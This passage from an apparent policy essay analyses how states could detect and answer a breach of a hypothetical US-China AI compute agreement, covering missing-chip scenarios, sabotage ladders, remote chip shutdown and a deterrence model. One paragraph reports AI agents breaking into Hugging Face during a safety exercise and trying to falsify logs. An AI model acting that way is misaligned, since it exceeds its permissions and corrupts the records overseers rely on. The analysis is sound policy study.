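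Waiting was also dangerous. If Khrushchev had refused to withdraw, Kennedy would have faced more operational missiles than on 20 October, and perhaps better-hidden ones. The delay proved safer because the quarantine and the bargain worked. The extra week was valuable because it produced a plan that did not depend on finding the warheads, which the United States still had not located.

The United States could have responded sooner by planning a quarantine before the crisis, but committing itself to an immediate attack would have removed the chance to reconsider. That loss is more serious where false alarms are likely, as in AI monitoring. The delay in the month before 16 October had no comparable benefit, because Kennedy's advisers could not deliberate about missiles they had not found. Finding the missiles earlier would have given them more time before any were ready to fire.

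## How a violation of an AI exposure agreement would be answered

No AI exposure agreement exists. By late November 2026 the United States and China, the two states whose participation would matter most, had agreed to discuss the risks of advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Any account of how a government would respond to a violation therefore has to rely on published proposals and the earlier disputes over missiles and reactors.

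### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 but did not reach a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. Their governments did announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China called it AI.

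The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

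In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

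A channel of this kind suits a government that wants to admit an accident, not one that is hiding chips. A government could still use it to ask quickly about a suspicious finding, and its rival could answer quickly if there is an innocent explanation.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling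 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on guardrails, but this is unconfirmed.

VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, an exposure agreement is a long way off.

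### Ten thousand missing chips

The most detailed draft of a related agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and gathers AI chips into declared, inspected facilities. A technical body would run the inspections. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two states, would oversee that body and decide by consensus.

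Suppose inspectors at a declared site in one of these two states find 10,000 fewer accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI systems) than the register lists. Suppose also that the missing chips are all H100s, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform a training run of 10²² operations. At that rate, the missing chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations a week and would exceed the draft's absolute limit of 10²⁴ in little more than a day. The breakout time is much longer. MIRI's team set the limit below the level at which they expect AI systems to be dangerous, and companies had already exceeded it by 2025. Nobody knows how much more computing a decisive lead would take, so the responding government would have to guess how long it had.

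The first sign of a violation could come within hours or take three months. The draft provides for continuous monitoring with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, which should reveal at once that thousands of chips have stopped working. If the operator defeated those measures, inspectors might discover the loss only when they checked the chips against the register, which each state updates at least every 90 days. In 90 days the missing chips could perform about 80 times the maximum computation permitted for a single training run.

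Inspectors would then have to rule out innocent explanations. A clerk may have entered a shipment twice, or the operator may have moved the chips to save them from a flood, since the draft lets a state report emergency transfers afterwards. Other explanations would not excuse the state, because ordinary transfers need approval and 14 days' notice, and broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A state that could not account for 10,000 chips would therefore be in breach whatever had happened to them.

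Inspectors could easily recount the chips at the declared site, but they would have a harder time finding the missing ones. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a violator could spread 10,000 of them across 625 rooms, each with a normally legal number. The draft forbids states to disperse chips this way, but inspectors would still have to detect the violation.

A party that suspected a particular site could request a challenge inspection. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days for Iran under the 2015 deal, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the 24 hours begin only when the Executive Council calls the inspection, which requires consensus, so the suspected state could veto the inspection of its own site. The draft's rules on challenge inspections also give the Council no deadline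 for deciding. Under snapback, by contrast, a veto could only help to restore the sanctions.

The other state could still confirm the violation for itself. In the draft, the United States and China each run their own verification programme and receive everything the technical body learns. They could also question researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so a rival might notice if several dozen of them disappeared. Publishing such evidence could expose its sources, the problem that slowed the American case against the 9M729 missile.

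It might also be unclear who was responsible. A company might have moved the chips without telling its government, or smugglers might have stolen them. The draft makes a state answerable for everything within its jurisdiction, so inspectors would not need to know who gave the order. Leaders would still want to know, because a government that had been robbed might help find the chips. A violator could exploit this by blaming a company, opening a criminal investigation and asking everyone to wait for the result.

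Even a leader who was certain that the rival government had taken the chips might hesitate. A president might want proof of what the chips were for, as George W. Bush did with Syria's reactor, and perhaps only someone inside the hidden project could provide it. Advisers would disagree about how many months remained, and the armed forces would want time to prepare for retaliation before their own government did anything provocative.

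The government would then have four main options, which it could combine.

| Response | What it could achieve | What could delay it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand the chips' return and access for inspectors | An end to the violation without force | Bargaining, which the violator has reason to prolong | The chips keep running in the meantime |
| Resume AI development | Denies the violator a lead | Restarting large training runs and reassembling research teams | A renewed race |
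| Sabotage | Slows the hidden project | Finding the project and gaining access to it | The attack fails unnoticed, or the victim retaliates elsewhere |
| Military strike | Destroys a known site at once | Finding the site, preparing forces and consulting allies | War between nuclear powers |

Sabotage and strikes can stop the hidden project only if the attacker knows where it is. An exposure agreement guarantees that declared data centres are within reach, so a government could attack those as punishment. But the missing chips would keep running and would make up a larger share of the violator's remaining computing power. Israel and the United States had a similar problem with Iran's uranium.

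A government can resume development without finding the chips. This is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, and it works only if the responder can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. A violator with a similar head start would not have to hide for long. They add that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against "the risk of nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). If a government joined because it feared losing control of such a system, building one would endanger that government too, so the violator might not believe its threat to do so.

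### What the proposals say about response

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of sabotage more than on a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can already disable each other's AI projects. But it does propose one element of an exposure agreement, a formal understanding, modelled on the ABM Treaty, that neither side will fortify its data centres.

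Their example of an escalation ladder has these rungs:

1. spying on AI developers
2. covert sabotage
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Each side should know the escalation ladder in advance, so that it does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth rung is probably unnecessary.

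They attach no times to the rungs, although climbing the ladder takes time. A government that tries covert sabotage first must wait to learn whether it worked, which may be hard to judge from outside. The three authors also warn that AI systems doing research without human help might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, three months on the lower rungs would give the violator as much progress as two and a half years at the old rate. Starting higher up would save time but give up the restraint that the ladder is supposed to provide.

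The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each side places computers where the other could destroy them, creating a threat called "mutually assured compute destruction".

Plan A's arrangement would mainly shorten preparation and execution, because the attacker would already know where the targets were and could reach them. Officials would still have to confirm a violation and decide to act.

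The arrangement also affects the incentive to strike first. A nuclear first strike is tempting if it can destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate. Destroying a rival's data centres would not protect one's own, provided the rival's forces can attack without them. Neither side would then gain much by striking first, as long as both have declared all their chips. A state with a large hidden reserve would lose less from mutual destruction than its rival, and might even welcome it. Finding hidden chips therefore helps keep the threat balanced as well as enforce the limits.

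Under MIRI's draft, enforcement begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, states could use other means to disrupt or slow the forbidden project. Less drastically, the technical body could pause a worrying training run, and it could have chips switched off if it could no longer verify their use.

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their proposed agreement leaves too little time to respond to a violation. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to start again. They would instead keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI services, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Governments spent years dealing with Iran's uranium enrichment, which gives little reason for optimism about political will.

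A July 2026 taxonomy of verification and enforcement measures for AI agreements does not specify the response to violations. Koch and colleagues found the same gap in writing on arms control.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is, and critics doubt that this is possible. Progress in AI comes partly from ideas and software, which satellites cannot see. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that states can use the threat of attack to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival had complied, so that no human inspector would learn the rival's secrets.

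This is a good answer for a large commercial laboratory but a weaker one for a secret state project that already has its chips. MAIM's proponents say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is plausible for the biggest ones. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 would need about 7 megawatts before cooling. A violator might hide a cluster of that size inside an existing industrial site.

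Small projects may also become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years 10,000 hidden chips could do what takes 90,000 today. Their draft bans some research for this reason. In the online discussion of Plan A, a critic complained that the plan did too little to stop discoveries that reduce computing needs, and a defender answered that it includes significant attempts to slow them. Another participant pointed out that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient method, each could run it in secret.

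A second difficulty is deciding what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses "an unacceptable risk". Each rival then judges privately where the threshold lies, and a developer could cross it without knowing. The responding state also has trouble deciding when to act, because each advance may look too small to justify a confrontation.

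They propose that states make their readiness to attack common knowledge and use inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary services. They do not claim to have solved the problem, and they list the definition of thresholds among the "wicked" problems that need continual adjustment. The fully automated research they fear most would be hard to use as a threshold, because AI systems could take over research gradually and governments would still have to agree on how much was too much.

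Critics also fear that sabotage would escalate. The victim of a cyberattack may mistake it for the start of a war, and a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory might start one. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more kinds of cyberattack so that they don't have to use missiles, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They add that MAIM works only among rational governments, which is one reason they want to keep AI chips away from extremists and rogue states.

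Remote sites would reduce casualties. Cyberattacks may be less safe than they look, because a victim can misjudge who is responsible. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese data centre while both countries were threatening sabotage, Beijing might retaliate for an attack that Washington had not ordered. The new incident channel would be most useful in such a case, if Washington learned of the break-in early enough to send a warning.

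Another objection to Plan A is that officials may explain evidence away. A minister who had championed the agreement would have to admit that it was failing and then recommend an enormously destructive response. Missing chips would nearly always have a possible innocent explanation, which would be easier to accept. The head of the Mossad dismissed the correct assessment of Syria's reactor even though he had no agreement to protect. Putting computers within reach does not correct this problem. Separate assessments by several agencies might help, particularly if some of the analysts had no part in negotiating the deal.

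### Agreed triggers

Governments could save time by deciding in advance what counts as a violation and what the consequences would be. For example, they might agree that if a state could not account for 1,000 chips within two weeks, the site the chips came from would shut down and inspectors could search elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because they prevent arguments about interpretation. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But that precise limit did not prevent the mistaken American accusation of 1987. Inspectors can count chips more reliably than analysts could measure explosions, but they may find it just as hard to tell what the chips have been used for.

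False alarms would be frequent if inspectors checked many sites. Suppose one country has 100 declared sites and inspectors check each four times a year. With the 5% false alarm rate that the IAEA usually accepts in its statistical tests, inspectors would get about 20 false alarms a year. If each led to a challenge inspection, false alarms alone would use up MIRI's annual allowance of 20 challenge inspections per country.

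Requiring a second, independent sign with the same error rate would cut false alarms to about one a year, and requiring a third would cut them to one every 20 years. But each extra check takes time, and real checks are rarely fully independent. For example, a mistake in the register would mislead everyone who relied on it.

Given these numbers, the first sign of trouble can automatically trigger an inspection, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but not an attack. A policy of automatic attack would also give states a reason to strike first that automatic inspection would not. If a state knows that its rival will bomb it once inspectors confirm a certain number of missing chips, it may attack before they finish counting.

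A violator could also stay just below any published threshold. And a trigger does not ensure that anyone will act; the Europeans left snapback unused for six years.

### Standing authority

Leaders could also authorise someone else to act without waiting for them. MIRI's draft does this on a small scale by letting the head of the technical body immediately change the computing limits, the size of permitted chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

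This could shorten the decision to a day, but it covers the agreement's rules rather than penalties for breaking them. It also favours a violator that sits on the Council, which can veto an extension and so has to hold out for only 30 days. A measure that stayed in force until the Council voted to lift it would remove that advantage, but it would also let an accuser keep a mistaken measure in place indefinitely. The agreement would therefore need some other way to end a measure, such as a fixed period in which the accused could demand an inspection.

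Standing orders to attack are much more dangerous. If an officer had been authorized in October 1962 to destroy the Soviet missile sites in Cuba once analysts confirmed them, he might have done so before Kennedy had second thoughts about bombing them. American analysts had identified the missiles correctly, so better detection would not have prevented the mistake.

A rival would also worry that such orders could go wrong. If it thought a faulty count could automatically trigger an attack, it might try to disable the forces or communications involved at the first sign of a crisis. Governments can reduce that danger by delegating only steps they can reverse, such as calling an inspection or suspending a training run, and leaving the decision to attack to their leaders. They can still prepare for an attack. The Pentagon's long study of Fordow suggests that preparation can make an attack quicker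 to carry out while leaders keep the final decision.

### Prearranged shutdown

The least violent way to respond quickly is to switch chips off. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" as a multilateral alternative to sabotage by one state. MIRI's draft allows for chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. After a false alarm, the operator could switch the chips back on, having lost some days of work, though people who depended on the service might suffer in the meantime.

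As drafted, the Council would presumably need consensus to use the switch, so the suspected state could veto its own shutdown. Making shutdown the default would avoid this. As a way to combat smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that shut down unless they regularly receive cryptographic permission to keep working. If both governments had to renew the permission every 30 days, stolen or hidden chips would stop within 30 days, even if officials had not yet found them, agreed on the evidence or decided what to do. In the example, the missing H100s could perform at most about 27 times the draft's limit before stopping, instead of 80 times in the 90 days between updates of the register.

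But each government could then disable the other's AI systems by refusing to renew. If armies and hospitals had come to rely on those systems, whoever refused first in a crisis would gain a large advantage, and both would know it. The governments could agree that if either refused, the chips on both sides would stop. An accuser would then lose the use of its own chips too, which should discourage frivolous accusations and remove much of the gain from acting first. It might also make a government with a sound case hesitate, and it would give an advantage to any state that had secretly acquired chips without the lock.

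The technology for monitoring chips remotely is not ready either. Scher and colleagues think it probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass it, and that some owners would refuse to install the software. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such controls to be perfectly secure. They suggest introducing stronger ones as new chips replace old ones, but a violator planning ahead would hide its old chips.

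Until the locks are reliable, MIRI's team proposes that inspectors stay at the declared sites or make sure the chips there remain switched off. Governments could arrange such a shutdown in advance and carry it out quickly, with little risk from a false alarm. It would deprive the violator of the chips it had left in place, but the 10,000 that started the dispute would still be running.

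## A model of response time and detection time in an AI pause

If one state secretly resumes AI development during an agreed pause, its rival can respond by resuming development too, even if it hasn't found the hidden chips. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, calculates how long the rival could safely wait and how much inspection it would need. The paper's model treats detection and response separately, so readers can compare the value of saving a month on each.

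### Catch-up time and the response window

Gan models two states, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader's discoveries. Copying helps less as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs more than six months to catch up.

Suppose copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and at first contributes *u* times as much progress as the follower's own research. If that research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months. When *u* is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the original lead, so a follower six months behind takes a year to catch up. Gan's main calculation also lets research speed up as computing grows and AI systems improve, but it uses the same six-month lead and twelve-month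 catch-up time.

Both figures follow AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group estimated that the United States led China by 4–8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative.

Under the pause, both states stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower may then secretly go on developing. Three quantities determine how long the leader has to respond:

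- Catch-up time (*T*) is how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. It serves as the breakout time.
- Implementation delay (*ℓ*) is how long the leader needs to restart its own development after a finding. Gan's leader decides at once, so *ℓ* is the whole response delay.
- The response window (*w*) is therefore *T* − *ℓ*.

The model treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but in Gan's own simulation the leader can recover. A follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader. The leader then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The results therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

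### How much inspection deters a breakout

Gan gives each state a value for every outcome. Survival is worth 1. Control of the technology is worth 4, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if neither state develops AI further, 80% if one does and 60% if both do. A state loses 0.8 by developing AI further and 0.2 by pausing.

| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Value |
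|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both states prefer the pause to a race, but each would do better by cheating undetected. If inspectors discover the violation within the response window, the rival restarts AI development and the violator gets only the value of a race.

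Monitoring intensity, *m*, is the average number of true findings a month that inspection would produce while a violation is under way. Findings come at random times, so the chance of getting none within *w* months is e^(−*mw*). A violator can then expect 1.0 if caught in time, plus an extra 2.2 if not:

expected value of cheating = 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)

Cheating does not pay if this is no more than 2.5, the value of keeping to the pause. That requires e^(−*mw*) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation, *ξ*. It rises as an undetected breakout becomes more attractive and falls as the pause does. The general condition is:

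*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*

With a 12-month window, *m* must be at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation, far longer than the follower needs to catch up. They would have only a 32% chance of finding it in time.

A 32% chance of being caught is enough because the violator has more to lose than to gain. Success is worth 0.7 more than keeping to the pause, but being caught is worth 2.2 less than success, so a 32% chance of being caught lowers the expected value of a violation by about 0.7, which cancels the gain.

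A state that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might try because its leaders valued control more than Gan assumes or underestimated the inspectors. Reducing the success rate to 10% would take a monitoring intensity of ln(10)/12 = 0.192, about six times the intensity needed for deterrence alone.

### What both states would pay

In Gan's model, each state can refuse an agreement that costs more than it is worth. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race. Gan sets each state's monitoring cost at 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months.

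An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence stays below this ceiling. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If a follower could catch up in six months, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates, no agreement would be possible at baseline costs.

Even with the full 12-month window, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of finding a violation in time. To catch nine out of ten violators, states would need to value the pause much more highly or monitor much more cheaply.

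The figure of 27 is an assumption, like the values placed on survival and control. The model is better evidence of how the quantities interact than of how long a real agreement would last. Even when the calculation favors a pause, the model does not guarantee one, because two states that each expect the other to race will both race.

### How growing computing power shortens the window

The leader's visible advantage stays the same during a pause, but both states can keep building data centres. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and so catches up faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

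| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Would both states pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

A detection deadline that is adequate when the pause begins can therefore become useless later. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met a one-year deadline, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

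If the states respond instantly, catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the two states would no longer find it worthwhile to deter each other. A one-month response delay brings that date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9, so each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

Halving the price of monitoring halves the critical window and keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8. By then, a violator would not have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart at the end of the 36-month pause. Doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start.

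States could also make the pause more valuable or cheating less valuable. Gan estimates that the agreement would last until month 25.5 if the follower committed to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could verify this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can make an agreement more stable by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead. In Gan's model, a smaller lead would reduce the value of an unanswered breakout. If that value fell from 3.2 to 2.8, the critical window would be about 3.3 months.

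### When the rivals are closer

Gan's main example gives the leader a comfortable margin, partly because 81% of the follower's initial progress depends on copying. A follower that does more of its own research slows less as it approaches the leader. If two states have equally advanced AI, a secret program in either one takes the lead immediately, and the outcome depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures this lead in months of progress by a full-speed program.

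| Rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which an agreement is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of progress from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, none from copying | 6.0 | Never |
| The same, with as much computing as the leader | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal capability, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
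| Equal capability, a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal capability, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal capability, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Deterring a follower that can catch up in 4.4 months requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the main example does. At half the baseline price, an agreement with such a follower could at least begin, because the critical window would then be only 3.45 months.

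If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. The main example assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that window too, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the last viable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

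### How fast computing might grow

The dates depend heavily on how fast computing grows. If it doubled every three months instead of every six, Gan's main agreement would last only until month 10.9.

Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, but computing grows faster in the model than it would during Plan A's pause. By Gan's account, Plan A halts development from 2035 to 2040. In a supplement by the AI Futures Project, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), computing grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034. The middle of that range is a doubling roughly every 18 months.

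If a 12-month lead is still decisive, putting this slower growth into Gan's formula for equal rivals moves the last viable date from month 12.4 to about month 31, which is still only about halfway through a five-year pause. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes a pause at an earlier stage of AI development than Plan A's.

Growth might also slow without an agreement. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertain returns will make investors expand in steps, and that larger projects take longer to complete. This forecast concerns commercial investment, but a government preparing to break out would have other reasons to build.

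Forethought suggests that governments stop building chips and data centres instead, and let AI improve slowly through better software. With computing power fixed, the window in Gan's model would no longer shrink during a pause. But Forethought acknowledges that software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

### What a month saved on each delay is worth

When both delays are fixed and known, a day saved on either counts equally. Gan's condition gives a different answer because the time of detection is random. The average wait for a finding is 1/*m*, so the deterrence condition can take this form:

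*ξ* × (average wait for a finding) + *ℓ* ≤ *T*

When *ξ* is 0.383, shortening the response by one month has the same effect as shortening the average time to detection by 2.6 months. A fair chance of early detection is enough to deter a violator, whereas the response delay follows every detection, however early.

In an invented example, a follower needs 100 days to catch up, inspectors need 120 days on average to find a violation, and the leader needs 60 days to respond. Deterrence again requires a 32% chance that inspectors find the violation in time, and the cost of monitoring does not matter.

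| Invented case | Average wait for a finding | Response delay | Response window | Chance of a timely finding | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 days | 60 days | 40 days | 28% | No |
| Detection 10 days faster | 110 days | 60 days | 40 days | 30% | No |
| Response 10 days faster | 120 days | 50 days | 50 days | 34% | Yes |
| Very slow response | Any | 100 days | None | 0% | No |
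| Instant response, no inspection | No finding | 0 days | 100 days | 0% | No |

Monitoring doesn't help once the response delay reaches the catch-up time, and even an instant response is useless if nobody ever finds the violation.

The advantage of a faster response also depends on how reliably the agreement must work. To keep the success rate of attempted breakouts below some level *β*, ln(1/*β*) must replace *ξ* in the condition. If governments will tolerate a 10% success rate, the average wait for detection counts 2.3 times as much as the response delay, so faster detection helps more. The two count equally at a success rate of about 37%. Response speed therefore matters more for making cheating unprofitable, but not for catching nearly every cheater.

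Time spent checking evidence is part of the detection delay, but it can matter as much as the response delay. If a suspicious signal comes at a random time and analysts then always need two months to confirm it, those months shorten the window just as a slower restart would. The United States spent years checking evidence about the 9M729 missile. For deterrence, confirming violations faster would therefore be as valuable as responding faster, and more valuable than searching more often.

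The price of each improvement also matters. In Gan's baseline the response is already instant, so only better or cheaper monitoring can help. Historical responses were slower; Israel took 177 days to bomb Syria's reactor. If restarting AI development took that long, the window would be 6.2 months at the start, too short for an agreement at the baseline price. At half that price, an agreement could begin but would fail between months 6 and 12.

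### When the rival may not respond

In Gan's baseline, the leader always restarts after a timely finding, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. That choice depends on how dangerous a race would be, and Gan's simulations of the same scenario give much higher risks than the baseline values. In the simulations, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. With those risks, the leader would rather be overtaken than start a race, so it would not carry out its threat to restart.

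Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. Before then, neither faster inspection nor a faster restart would deter the follower, because the leader would not want to restart. Once the threat is believable, the agreement would be viable only until month 10.4 at the baseline price of monitoring.

Even a leader with good reason to respond may not do so, as Iklé warned. Gan's calculation can be adjusted to account for this. If the violator thinks its rival is only 50% likely to respond to a timely finding, inspectors need a 64% chance of producing one to deter it, instead of 32%. That is more than the two states would pay for, even with a 12-month window. If the violator puts the chance of a response below 32%, even certain and immediate detection would not deter it.

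After watching the Europeans leave snapback unused for six years, a violator might reasonably have doubted that they would respond at all, and a shorter procedure would not have removed that doubt.

### If the response is an attack

An exposure agreement may rely on destroying the violator's computers instead of racing it. Catch-up time is then the wrong deadline. What replaces *T* is the time until an attack can no longer deprive the violator of what it has gained, which depends on whichever of these comes first:

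- It finishes the AI system it wanted.
- It copies the system to places the attacker cannot find.
- It moves or fortifies its chips.
- It becomes able to stop the attack.

Since an attacker has to know where the project is, *m* would now have to count only findings that identify a target. Response delay would include the time needed to locate any parts of the project that the violator had moved, decide on the attack, and carry it out.

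This deadline could be very short. Forethought considers a case in which Plan A collapses after years of building computers, and AI systems then begin improving themselves rapidly. Using the AI Futures Project's estimates, it calculates that a burst of progress that would have taken a year might take two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and as little as a day if it failed in 2040. These are extrapolations far beyond any measured rate of progress. The response over Cuba took 12 days from confirmation to the Soviet agreement to withdraw. If the deadline were two weeks, a response that quick would leave two days for detection.

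The violator might also copy its AI system elsewhere just before the attack, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Forethought therefore treats detecting the violation, destroying the computers and deciding to destroy them as separate problems. It is most worried about the decision, because a state that attacks must expect to lose its own data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and much of each other's robotic industry.

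The losses might also be unequal. Forethought estimates that mutual destruction would reduce China's computing from about half of America's to a tenth, because the United States would have more old chips in storage. China would then have a strong reason not to respond to an American violation.

A harsher response could deter a violator even with a lower chance of a timely finding. If an attack left the violator with a value of 0 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race, the chance needed for deterrence would fall from 32% to 22%. But this helps only if the violator believes the attack will happen, and an attack that ruins both economies is less credible than a restart.

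False alarms would also do more damage if the response were bombing. In Gan's model, findings are always true and public, so more monitoring never leads to a mistaken response. Real inspectors who search harder will usually raise more false alarms. A government would want more proof before bombing a nuclear-armed rival than before resuming research, and the extra checking would use up some of the short time available to act.

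Forethought suggests that, as computing power accumulates, governments might program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the delay in deciding and most of the doubt about whether anyone would respond, but it would carry the same dangers as standing orders to attack.
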